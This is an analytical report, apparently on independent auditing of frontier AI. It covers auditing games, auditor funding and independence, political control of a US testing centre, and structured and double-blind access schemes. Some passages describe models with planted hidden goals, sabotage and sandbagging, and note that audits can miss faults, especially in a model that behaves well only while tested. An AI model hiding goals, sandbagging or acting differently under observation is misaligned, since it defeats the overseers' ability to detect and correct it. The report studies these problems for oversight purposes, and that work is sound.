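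Bowman had about 2,100 test conversations from an automated auditor. The auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The conversations contained evidence against the other two, but the auditor's average scores and summary did not show it. Bowman found it by reading the most suspicious conversations, including one in which the model's private reasoning mentioned its "actual hidden goal". An outsider without access to the reasoning, or without Bowman's knowledge of how Anthropic works, would probably have had more trouble finding the evidence.

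### What a clean result is worth

Casper and colleagues' point about finite queries is a matter of logic, so no experiment can refute it. A test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, and therefore on the risk. More testers or more days can raise that bound but can't lower it. Suppose a tester gets a model to complete four steps of a ten-step cyberattack. The model can then do at least four, and perhaps more with better tools. If a second tester gets it to complete six, the bound rises to six. If a third manages only three, the bound stays at six, because the model has already completed six.

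A search that finds nothing doesn't change the bound, but it can make a hidden fault less likely, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Suppose auditors think there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain serious fault, and that a tester has a 20% chance of finding such a fault on any one day. The table shows how likely they should think the fault is after finding nothing. These percentages are invented, but Apollo Research did have three days with GPT-6 Astra, and 20 working days is the minimum at the lowest Access Level.

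| Search | Chance of missing the fault if it exists | Chance that it exists after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One tester, 3 days | 51% | 18% |
| Two testers, 3 days | 26% | 10% |
| One tester, 20 days | 1% | 0.5% |
| One tester, 20 days, when half of such faults are impossible to find with this access | 51% | 18% |

The first row is 0.8 cubed, a 51% chance of missing the fault. Twenty days with the wrong access leaves as much doubt as three days with the right access. A second tester also helps less than the table implies if both use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same things. Adding people with different backgrounds is therefore more useful than adding people with the same background.

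Auditors who look inside the model still face this problem. In Casper and colleagues' example, an auditor fails to find a classifier that can read the user's politics from the activations, but someone else might build a better classifier and succeed. Until researchers understand a model's internals much more completely, a failed search of the activations can't prove that the information is absent.

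Longer searches also turn up more false leads. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor tried to identify planted quirks from a model's answers to direct questions. It was at least partly right 38% of the time with three answers, and identified the quirk exactly 62% of the time with 50. But when it saw 50 answers from an ordinary model that had been told not to deny having goals, it correctly concluded only 8% of the time that the model had no hidden quirk. It usually decided that the model secretly wanted to keep users engaged.

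Liu and Yang had the same trouble with Astra, since 60% of the checkable problems it reported failed their check. An auditor who reports many faults may therefore be no better than one who reports few. The simplest remedy is to also test auditors on some models without faults, as UK AISI did.

### Few teams, planted faults and older models

All these success rates are rough. The sandbagging game had one team of auditors and, counting a practice round, ten models. Taylor and colleagues say this sample is too small to estimate how often their methods would work in general. AI agents can repeat a test hundreds of times, but they make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation.

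Planted faults may also differ from natural ones in ways that make them easier or harder to find. Narrow training tends to leave clear traces in a model's internals, which makes the fault easier to find. But researchers often train the model to resist questioning, which may make it harder to catch than a model that developed a fault by accident. Karvonen and colleagues note in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours will help as much with natural ones.

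Most of the models were small or old. The main AuditBench results and both sandbaggers in UK AISI's final game used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024. The largest model Lamerton and Roger used was less than half that size. Bowman's two-hour audit examined a much stronger model, but it did not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues did not study a saboteur that notices it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over, leaving that case for later work. The case matters more now that Astra's reasoning often refers to being tested.

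The evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Samuel Marks of Anthropic is an author of at least seven of these studies, including the original game and UK AISI's. That doesn't make the results wrong, but groups with other methods and no ties to a developer have repeated very little of this work.

These games also test only one part of an audit, finding a fault in a model. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on a company's safety claims and records, by planting a false claim or removing a record and seeing whether auditors with different access notice.

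## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor who finds a fault must also be free to report it. A developer can put pressure on an auditor through money, contract terms, or the prospect of a job. Government auditors also face pressure from politicians, who may care which companies do badly in an audit. An organisation can be safe from one kind of pressure and exposed to another. METR, for instance, charges developers nothing for its evaluations, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates.

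Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both commercial and political influence. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for exploring other ways to pay for audits. These measures mainly address commercial influence. That makes sense in a paper about private auditors, but the largest known team of outside testers, at UK AISI, works for a government.

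### Who pays

METR relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from large donors. Developers have given it free access to their models and free computing credits. Apollo Research began in 2023 on philanthropic grants and has since moved towards commercial work. Irregular is a for-profit company that sells its testing to developers. In September 2025 it announced $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia had also invested in OpenAI, one of Irregular's customers.

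AVERI wants to promote audits, so it has more reason than most organizations to avoid taking developers' money. Kahn reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed to employ 14 people for two years. The donors included Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably gain business if audits became common. Some current and former employees of frontier developers had also donated, but no executives had.

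Grants are usually better for independence than fees, because a developer can't stop a grant when it dislikes a report. But the donors may have their own ties to the industry. For example, SecureBio receives support from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. This doesn't mean that anyone has pressured SecureBio, but finding out who could pressure an evaluator requires looking at its donors' investments as well as its customers.

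Free model use is harder to classify. It isn't income, and METR's staff get their salaries whatever they report. But an evaluator that had to pay the public price for thousands of long tests would run fewer of them, and no public price exists for an unreleased model. A developer can therefore pressure even an evaluator that takes no fees.

In an "auditee pays" arrangement, the company under audit chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The usual example of the risk is Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen would have put both payments at risk if it had refused to approve the accounts.

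Documents that congressional investigators released in 2002 show that senior Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew Enron's accounting was aggressive and noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. The documents also show that Carl Bass, a partner in the group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off its work.

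Andersen could easily have done without Enron's $52 million, which was only about 0.6% of its worldwide revenue, but the partners who ran the account depended on it for their standing in the firm. AI evaluators are much smaller, so the whole organisation may depend on one client. AVERI's budget works out at about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, an organisation of Apollo's size in January 2026 (15 to 20 people) would cost $7 million to $9 million a year to run, and a single AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cover 11% to 14% of that. An evaluator that loses a client also can't easily find another, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

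The newest audit plans mostly keep this arrangement. The six companies that made a pledge to the White House will hire their own auditors, and the Illinois law requires developers to commission their own. Both plans still have some value, since financial audits also work this way and are much better than nothing. But after Enron, Congress banned accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and put board members who are independent of management in charge of hiring the auditor. An AI evaluator can still sell a developer advice on its safeguards and then test those same safeguards.

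### Other ways to pay

Insurers could pay for audits. An insurer that covers the damage wants to know about faults before it sets the premium, so it has little reason to prefer a lenient auditor. American insurers helped set up Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire risk. It later came to rely on fees from manufacturers, so even a tester that insurers founded can end up being paid by the companies it tests.

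Insurance covers only part of the problem, though. A policy's limit caps what the insurer has to pay. Damage from a pandemic started with a model's help would far exceed that limit, so the insurer would have little financial reason to pay for the most expensive biological tests. Brundage and colleagues also report that insurers have asked governments to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. If they may, they have no reason to pay for audits of those risks. Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, so the paper isn't a fully independent source on insurance.

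Under a levy, each developer would pay into a fund according to its size, and the amount wouldn't depend on the audit's result. The American body that oversees the auditors of public companies gets most of its money this way. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in the Illinois law, a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of revenue. The hard part is deciding who controls the fund, because a body run by the industry might hire undemanding auditors for everyone.

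A regulator could also choose the auditors itself and pay them from a common pool. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Auditors later also received a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

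The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence than Enron, because it compares similar plants under two sets of rules. It can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment, since the researchers introduced that together with random assignment and repeat measurements. It would also be hard to copy for frontier AI, because random assignment needs several teams that could each do the job. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but in some AI specialities there may be only one or two capable teams.

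### What the contract allows

A developer that gives an evaluator non-public information usually does so under a private contract. Brundage and colleagues write that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. An evaluator with no financial ties to the developer may still sign such a contract, because the alternative is no access.

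In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR explained that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. OpenAI could therefore have blocked the text, and readers don't know whether it asked for changes.

Some review by the company is reasonable, since a tester may have misread a log, or a sentence may tell attackers how to get past a filter. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors, without any influence on the conclusions. But the same reviewer can correct errors and influence the conclusions at once. A lawyer may be right that a paragraph is commercially sensitive, and cutting it may also remove the most embarrassing finding in the report. An outside referee could settle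 such disputes, or the auditor could publish a count of the company's cuts and the reason for each.

Contracts can also stop an auditor from disclosing its relationship with a developer. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. It agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch's contract prevented it from revealing OpenAI's involvement until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December and reported a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying, and Epoch later said it should have been more open with them.

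The scope of an audit may matter more than the right to edit the report. METR's review of the Hugging Face incident, for example, left out training. An auditor can report honestly and still examine the wrong part of the company, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and change the scope when they find something new.

Even a generous contract usually covers only one model. The evaluator will want to test the next one too, and the developer doesn't have to invite it back. There is no sign that UK AISI's earlier findings had annoyed Anthropic before the company withheld Mythos 5.1. But other evaluators will have noticed that a developer can drop even the largest government tester without giving a reason, and most evaluators are much easier to replace. Dropping a respected evaluator after a bad report would look terrible for the developer, but this protects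 well-known organisations better than new ones.

AEF-1, the standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum terms for outside evaluations, including terms on publishing. Its main value is probably in bargaining. A small evaluator that asks alone for the right to publish may lose the job to someone less demanding. If most evaluators ask for the same terms, the developer has few alternatives. This works only while evaluators keep asking for those terms, and a new company that wants its first big customer has a strong incentive to accept weaker ones. AEF-1 also can't make a developer invite an evaluator back for the next model.

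### Where auditors used to work

People move easily between developers, evaluators and governments. After leaving OpenAI, Paul Christiano founded the research centre where METR began and served as a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. He gave up the trustee role when he joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had tested while she led it.

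Nobody has shown that any of these people went easy on a past or future employer. The worry is small decisions that leave no trace, such as whether to investigate an odd result for another day or how strongly to word a finding. Given the gap in pay, many testers must at least have considered working at a developer, and those who hope to may not want a reputation there for being difficult. Former employees may feel loyal to old colleagues or still own shares. Some may instead be biased against the company because they left out of distrust for its managers.

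The usual remedy is a cooling-off period. After Enron, American law made members of an audit team wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the company they had audited. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for AI auditors in both directions, so that people who leave a developer also wait before auditing it.

The objection to a two-year wait is that auditors gain much of their skill by working at a developer, because people who have seen a company from the inside know where problems are likely to be. They may also be much less useful after two years away. Brundage and his co-authors partly agree and would allow exceptions while experts are so scarce.

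A waiting period that applied only to a person's former employer would avoid most of the loss of eligible auditors. Former OpenAI staff could audit Google DeepMind immediately, provided they had sold their OpenAI shares so that they wouldn't profit when a rival did badly. The rule for people leaving audit jobs is harder to get right. If UK AISI's staff could not join any developer for a year after leaving, some people would never take a job at the institute, which already pays far less than the companies do. Even a ban on joining only the companies whose models a person had recently tested might rule out every leading developer for an experienced tester.

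In 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, as head of the American centre. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people believed the same (Khanna (2026)). If they are right, Burns's background at a developer counted against him, but for reasons that had little to do with whether he would be too kind to a former employer.

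### Who directs CAISSI

Congress funds the American centre, so no developer can cut its budget, but the centre is vulnerable to political direction. According to ABC News, the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also served as the centre's acting director since Burns's successor resigned in July.

The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but its staff seem to answer increasingly to the White House. In November 2026 two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters, citing an October article in The Information, reported that about six months earlier Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited two White House officials, science director Michael Kratsios and national cyber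 director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. It added that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

These accounts are consistent, though both rely on unnamed people. They suggest that White House control began around April, the month of Burns's removal and well before the informal reporting became news. In October President Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. A tester at the centre with an awkward finding could now have to satisfy an acting director, a cabinet secretary and several White House officials.

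Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Part of the difficulty is that the centre's official tasks may conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main contact in the government. Its tasks include testing American models for dangers, guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries, and helping ensure American dominance of international standards. A report that an American model has weak safeguards would serve the first task but might undermine the other two.

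Others argue that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders were moved closer to where AI decisions are made because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A tester who can reach decision-makers before a launch may prevent more harm than one who publishes a careful report that nobody reads. But the centre's budget was still $10 million in November. And if the centre uses its influence in private, outsiders can't tell whether that made a model safer or only led the centre to say less publicly.

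UK AISI has a milder version of the same problem. It is part of a government that wants American AI companies to invest in Britain. On the day ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. But the institute has continued to publish weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since then.

### What the centre has published since June

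In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review. A month earlier, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department had removed a description of the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without giving a reason.

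Politicians from both parties objected. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre resume publishing (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In his letter, Budd (2026) argued that the centre's research helps American companies that build models and tests. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

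That is too broad. NIST lists the centre's publications on its website, and at least five of them appeared after the reported pause.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Test of a Chinese model |
| 23 July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Test of a Chinese model |
| Between mid-August and mid-October | Item on GLM-5.3 | About a Chinese model |
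| 16 October | Ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents | Guidance for developers and evaluators |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring how much AI helps people do a task | Guidance for evaluators |

The centre published its GLM-5.2 assessment less than three weeks after Budd's letter. If the pause ever covered Chinese models, it was short. The centre and two security agencies issued the incident guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which includes advice that developers tell the public about incidents. The November draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027. Of the five documents, only this draft came out after the Associated Press story.

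None of the five is an assessment of a named American model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" as a group. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached 28.5. The most capable models, also unnamed, completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI's own report on Mythos Preview in April used the same simulation and named the model. CAISI may have left the names out because the report was about Kimi K3, or because its agreements with the companies require it.

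The pause explains less of this than the news stories suggest. The last assessment of an American model in NIST's list appears to be a joint test with the British institute in late 2024, before President Trump took office. The model assessments that stand out in the list from the 18 months before the pause are all of Chinese systems. So the centre had mostly stopped publishing on American models long before the June instruction to pause. That instruction may have kept it from resuming, but nobody outside the government knows which reports were awaiting publication.

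The content of the reports on Chinese models may also have changed. In August, Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in these models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack*, 2026). The record supports this for at least one model. The centre's 2025 report on DeepSeek's models measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's account of events, but the stated scope of its GLM-5.2 report covers only capabilities, security and safeguards (CAISI). NIST still lists "malign foreign influence" among the subjects the centre should study.

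Political direction is one possible reason, but this administration has little obvious motive to protect a Chinese company from criticism. Lack of time is at least as likely. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, so a small staff had 22 days and may have dropped the part they thought least urgent.

### Whether dependence has changed a finding

There is good evidence that dependence has affected what AI evaluators examine and what the public gets to read. OpenAI and METR agreed on a scope that left out training. Epoch could not say who had paid for its test. The White House told the American centre to pause its reports. No public case shows an evaluator changing a result because of money, a contract, a job or a politician, and the published findings in these three cases may be accurate, but readers got less information than a freer auditor would have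 given them.

Evaluators who depend on developers also publish findings those developers are unlikely to welcome. Apollo wrote that its three days with GPT-6 Astra gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10% on FrontierMath, when OpenAI had announced more than 25%. The two tests used different versions of the model and the problem set, so Epoch did not accuse OpenAI of cheating. But its decision to publish the lower score suggests that pleasing OpenAI was not its main priority.

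These examples are only partly reassuring, because outsiders see what evaluators published but not what they softened or dropped. In Gujarat, too, the auditors' reports looked normal until someone measured the emissions again.

Bond ratings offer another warning from outside AI. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012) and found that Moody's ratings were higher. When Standard & Poor's began charging the companies too, in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This shift didn't require bribery, and no single rating would have looked suspicious.

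AI evaluators could run a similar check on themselves. Two teams would test the same model with the same access, one paid by the developer and the other by a neutral fund, and a third group would compare their reports without knowing who paid for each. A single comparison would prove little, since two honest teams can easily disagree. Detecting a modest bias might take dozens of comparisons, each occupying two of the very few available teams. Until someone does this, evidence from other industries is the best guide available, and it gives good reason to expect some bias when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

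## Whether structured access widens scrutiny

Readers have reason to doubt an auditor the company chose and paid, and there are too few teams for anyone to routinely repeat an audit. Both problems would shrink if many more people could examine frontier models without endangering developers' secrets. The main proposal for achieving this is structured access, in which the developer keeps control of the model and limits what outsiders can do with it and take away. So far, these arrangements have let in far more people who want to use a frontier model than who want to check one.

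### From preventing misuse to enabling research

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines the term as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, built "through technical and often bureaucratic means". The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around the limits by altering or copying the system. The paper's main example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users over the internet instead of publishing its weights.

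The argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Someone who has the weights can copy them, share them, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. Someone who can only use the model can do none of this. Shevlane thought that publishing part of the information was a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers had tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

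Structured access was meant mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and scrutiny was a side benefit. Shevlane mentioned that academics could run interpretability tests on a private model at arm's length. The same controls let a developer decide who may examine its model. Shevlane argued that this need not concentrate power in the companies, because they could let someone else decide who gets access, or governments could regulate them.

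Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what safety researchers needed from structured access. They analysed 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of the 12, all based mainly at universities, said that access helped determine which projects they took on. Eight complained about missing information. In one published case, an author attributed a model's behaviour to a training method, then learned from several sources that the developer had not used it.

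Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API", an interface that would give trusted researchers more access than the commercial one. Researchers could learn about the model's size and training, see its log-probabilities, and fine-tune it. Old versions would stay available so that others could repeat the research. The API would also include families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

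An interface like this can also let researchers study some of a model's internals without releasing the weights. To test whether a probe can detect lying from the model's activations, a researcher could have the developer's server train the probe and report its accuracy without revealing the activations. The researcher could also have the server set part of the model to zero while the model answers a question, then see how the answer changes.

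The interviewed researchers thought plain querying was enough for many evaluations at the time. Later auditing experiments mostly support this view, though UK AISI's sandbagging game also showed the value of fine-tuning. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found developers' interfaces too shallow and inflexible for much outside research.

### A double-blind test, step by step

An ordinary interface protects the developer's secrets, but it exposes the evaluator's questions to the developer because they pass through the developer's computers. Google's double-blind test of a small Gemini model was meant to protect both. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the test worked.

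The test ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses this number to sign a fingerprint of the software the computer is running, and anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. If the fingerprint matches the software both sides agreed on, they know what the computer will do with their secrets before they send them.

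The full procedure uses PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, and has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
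4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its material for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads the real material. It may black out secret parts of its code, provided the software can confirm that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it.

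AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. AVERI's staff encrypted them, then decrypted and judged the model's replies themselves. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The enclave hid both the questions and the replies from Google DeepMind, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

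AVERI had to take more on trust than the seven steps suggest. Gemini runs on proprietary code, and replacing that code with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, and outsiders could not rebuild part of that software to check its fingerprint.

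Google, the company under test, also owned the cloud computers, while the method assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't conspire against the user. An evaluator who suspected Google of wanting the questions would therefore get less reassurance than "double-blind" implies. The arrangement was still safer than sending the questions through the usual interface, because it made an accidental leak much less likely. Andrew Trask, the paper's lead author, is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined, so a security review by someone with no stake in the method would be useful.

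Trask and colleagues give no test scores and no price. They say computing slows by less than 5% and the main demand is now on people's time, for legal agreements and for reading code. The only timings come from a 2024 rehearsal that OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the rehearsal took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data and computing the result took 71 seconds, and preparing and approving the work took the other 96% of the time. With real secrets and company lawyers, approval presumably took much longer.

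Developing the software cost far more. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, that would pay for 18 to 36 of the lightest audits. The comparison is a little unfair, because many evaluators could reuse the software, and NIST is separately collaborating with OpenMined to run evaluations on it.

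The method also has to work on larger models. The Gemini test used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such chips just to store its parameters, even at one byte each. When many chips work together, the timing of the messages between them may reveal details of the model's design.

The double-blind test let AVERI and the Singapore institute reuse their questions, but it did not give them deeper access to the model. They sent it questions and read its replies, as any customer could. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect reusing questions to matter most for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity, where good questions are hard to write and dangerous to leak. An enclave could also run code that analyzes activations and releases only the conclusions, which would give evaluators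 something like Bucknall and Trager's research API without requiring them to reveal their methods.

### Who gets in, and what they may do

Technology determines what outsiders can safely see, but someone still has to decide who gets access. A scheme meaningfully widens scrutiny if it admits people who had no access before, shows them more than a customer sees, and lets them choose what to investigate and publish what they find. The table applies this test to several schemes and to open-weight models, which need no scheme.

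| Scheme | New people | More than a customer sees | Choose the question | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free or cheap use for researchers | Those who couldn't afford it | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Legal safe harbour | Those who feared a ban or lawsuit | No | Yes | Yes, after warning the company |
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations | Yes | About their own software | About their own software |
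| Government review under Executive Order 14409 | A few agencies | Yes | Yes, on cyber capability | Only what officials release |
| "Trusted partners" under the same order | No number given | Yes | For cyber defence | No terms given |
| Open weights | Anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Researcher programmes and safe harbours

Subsidies bring in more researchers. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments large enough for statistically sound results could get expensive, and OpenAI had a programme that lowered the price for researchers. Anthropic supports outside work on benchmarks through its External Researcher Access Program, though its May 2026 account of that work doesn't include the number of people admitted. Subsidised researchers don't necessarily see more of the system than ordinary customers do.

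A fellowship at a developer can offer a closer look at its systems, since fellows work alongside the company's staff and may get to use internal tools or unreleased models. But the company picks the fellows and has a large say in what they study, so fellowships are better for training future auditors than for conducting audits.

Developers who choose whom to admit may favour people they already know. Meta's 2022 language model, OPT-175B, had an access programme for people in universities, government and civil society. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) asks how such programmes can avoid entrenching the field's inequalities. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers set up a programme with an independent mediator. The mediator would be the outside decision-maker that Shevlane had suggested, and could admit a critic whom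 the company would turn down.

In 2026 some safety researchers began to complain that even as paying customers they couldn't see as much as they needed. One commented on a forum post from the middle of the year, *Model access for third-parties*, that cybersecurity filters had become a huge problem for their work on controlling AI systems. Another commenter, at the research group Forethought, wrote that Anthropic's Fable model often blocked ordinary strategy research. OpenAI and Anthropic both let vetted security professionals work with fewer cyber safeguards, but a commenter knew of no equivalent for people whose work triggers the filters on AI research. These are only a few people's experiences, but they suggest that developers have made exceptions for security professionals sooner than for people who study the models.

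The same discussion shows why it is hard to count who has special access. METR has said publicly that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for a pre-release test. But a METR researcher wrote that, as far as they knew, METR had made no public statement about its access to models it hadn't yet reported on. One participant defended this silence, arguing that developers would grant less access if every grant led other groups to ask for the same. Others thought it was clearly bad for evaluators to be unable to complain in public. The critics have the better argument, at least for models already on sale, because a developer can easily turn down a request, while the public can learn that an evaluator lacked what it needed only if the evaluator says so.

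A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its products in good faith. Mozilla recommends one, along with clear rules for reporting flaws and a fast appeal for researchers affected by a company's moderation. A safe harbour is probably the cheapest measure a developer could take, and it leaves researchers free to choose their questions and publish. Because nobody has to apply, the company can't screen out its critics, but nobody can count how many people the safe harbour has admitted either.

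A safe harbour gives researchers no additional access, and it binds only the company that offers it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and it has no exception for researchers. Written permission from the developer should still help, because the main computer crime law the order cites concerns access without authorisation. But that permission would not cover a test in which the model attacks someone else's system.

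### Project Glasswing

Glasswing is the largest of these schemes with a published number of participants. The first 50 or so organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software after the first month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

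But these findings are about browsers and networks. A bank that scans its own code with Mythos learns whether the code is safe, not whether the model hides its abilities in tests, whether thieves could copy the weights, or whether Anthropic followed its own release policy. Early access for defenders therefore doesn't amount to access for auditors, even when the defenders are highly skilled and the model is the same.

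The partners' work does test one of Anthropic's claims, that Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws, and Mozilla's result supports it. The totals are harder to check because Anthropic compiled them and has withheld most of the details until users have had time to install the fixes. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls this a big problem and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Security researchers normally wait about 90 days before publishing a flaw, so the delay was reasonable in May, but that practice would not justify withholding the details permanently.

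Mythos flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, and 62% were real and serious. Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all kinds and knew of 97 fixes, or about 6% (Anthropic's public dashboard, quoted in Openwall, 2026). Some volunteer maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. So wider access to a model can increase the work for scarce experts faster than it adds experts.

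Very few organisations received Mythos to evaluate it. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, UK AISI was the only one outside the United States, and it published an evaluation within a week. By June, about 200 organisations had the model for defensive use, but the public's best independent account of its dangers came from a single institute.

### The trusted partners of Executive Order 14409

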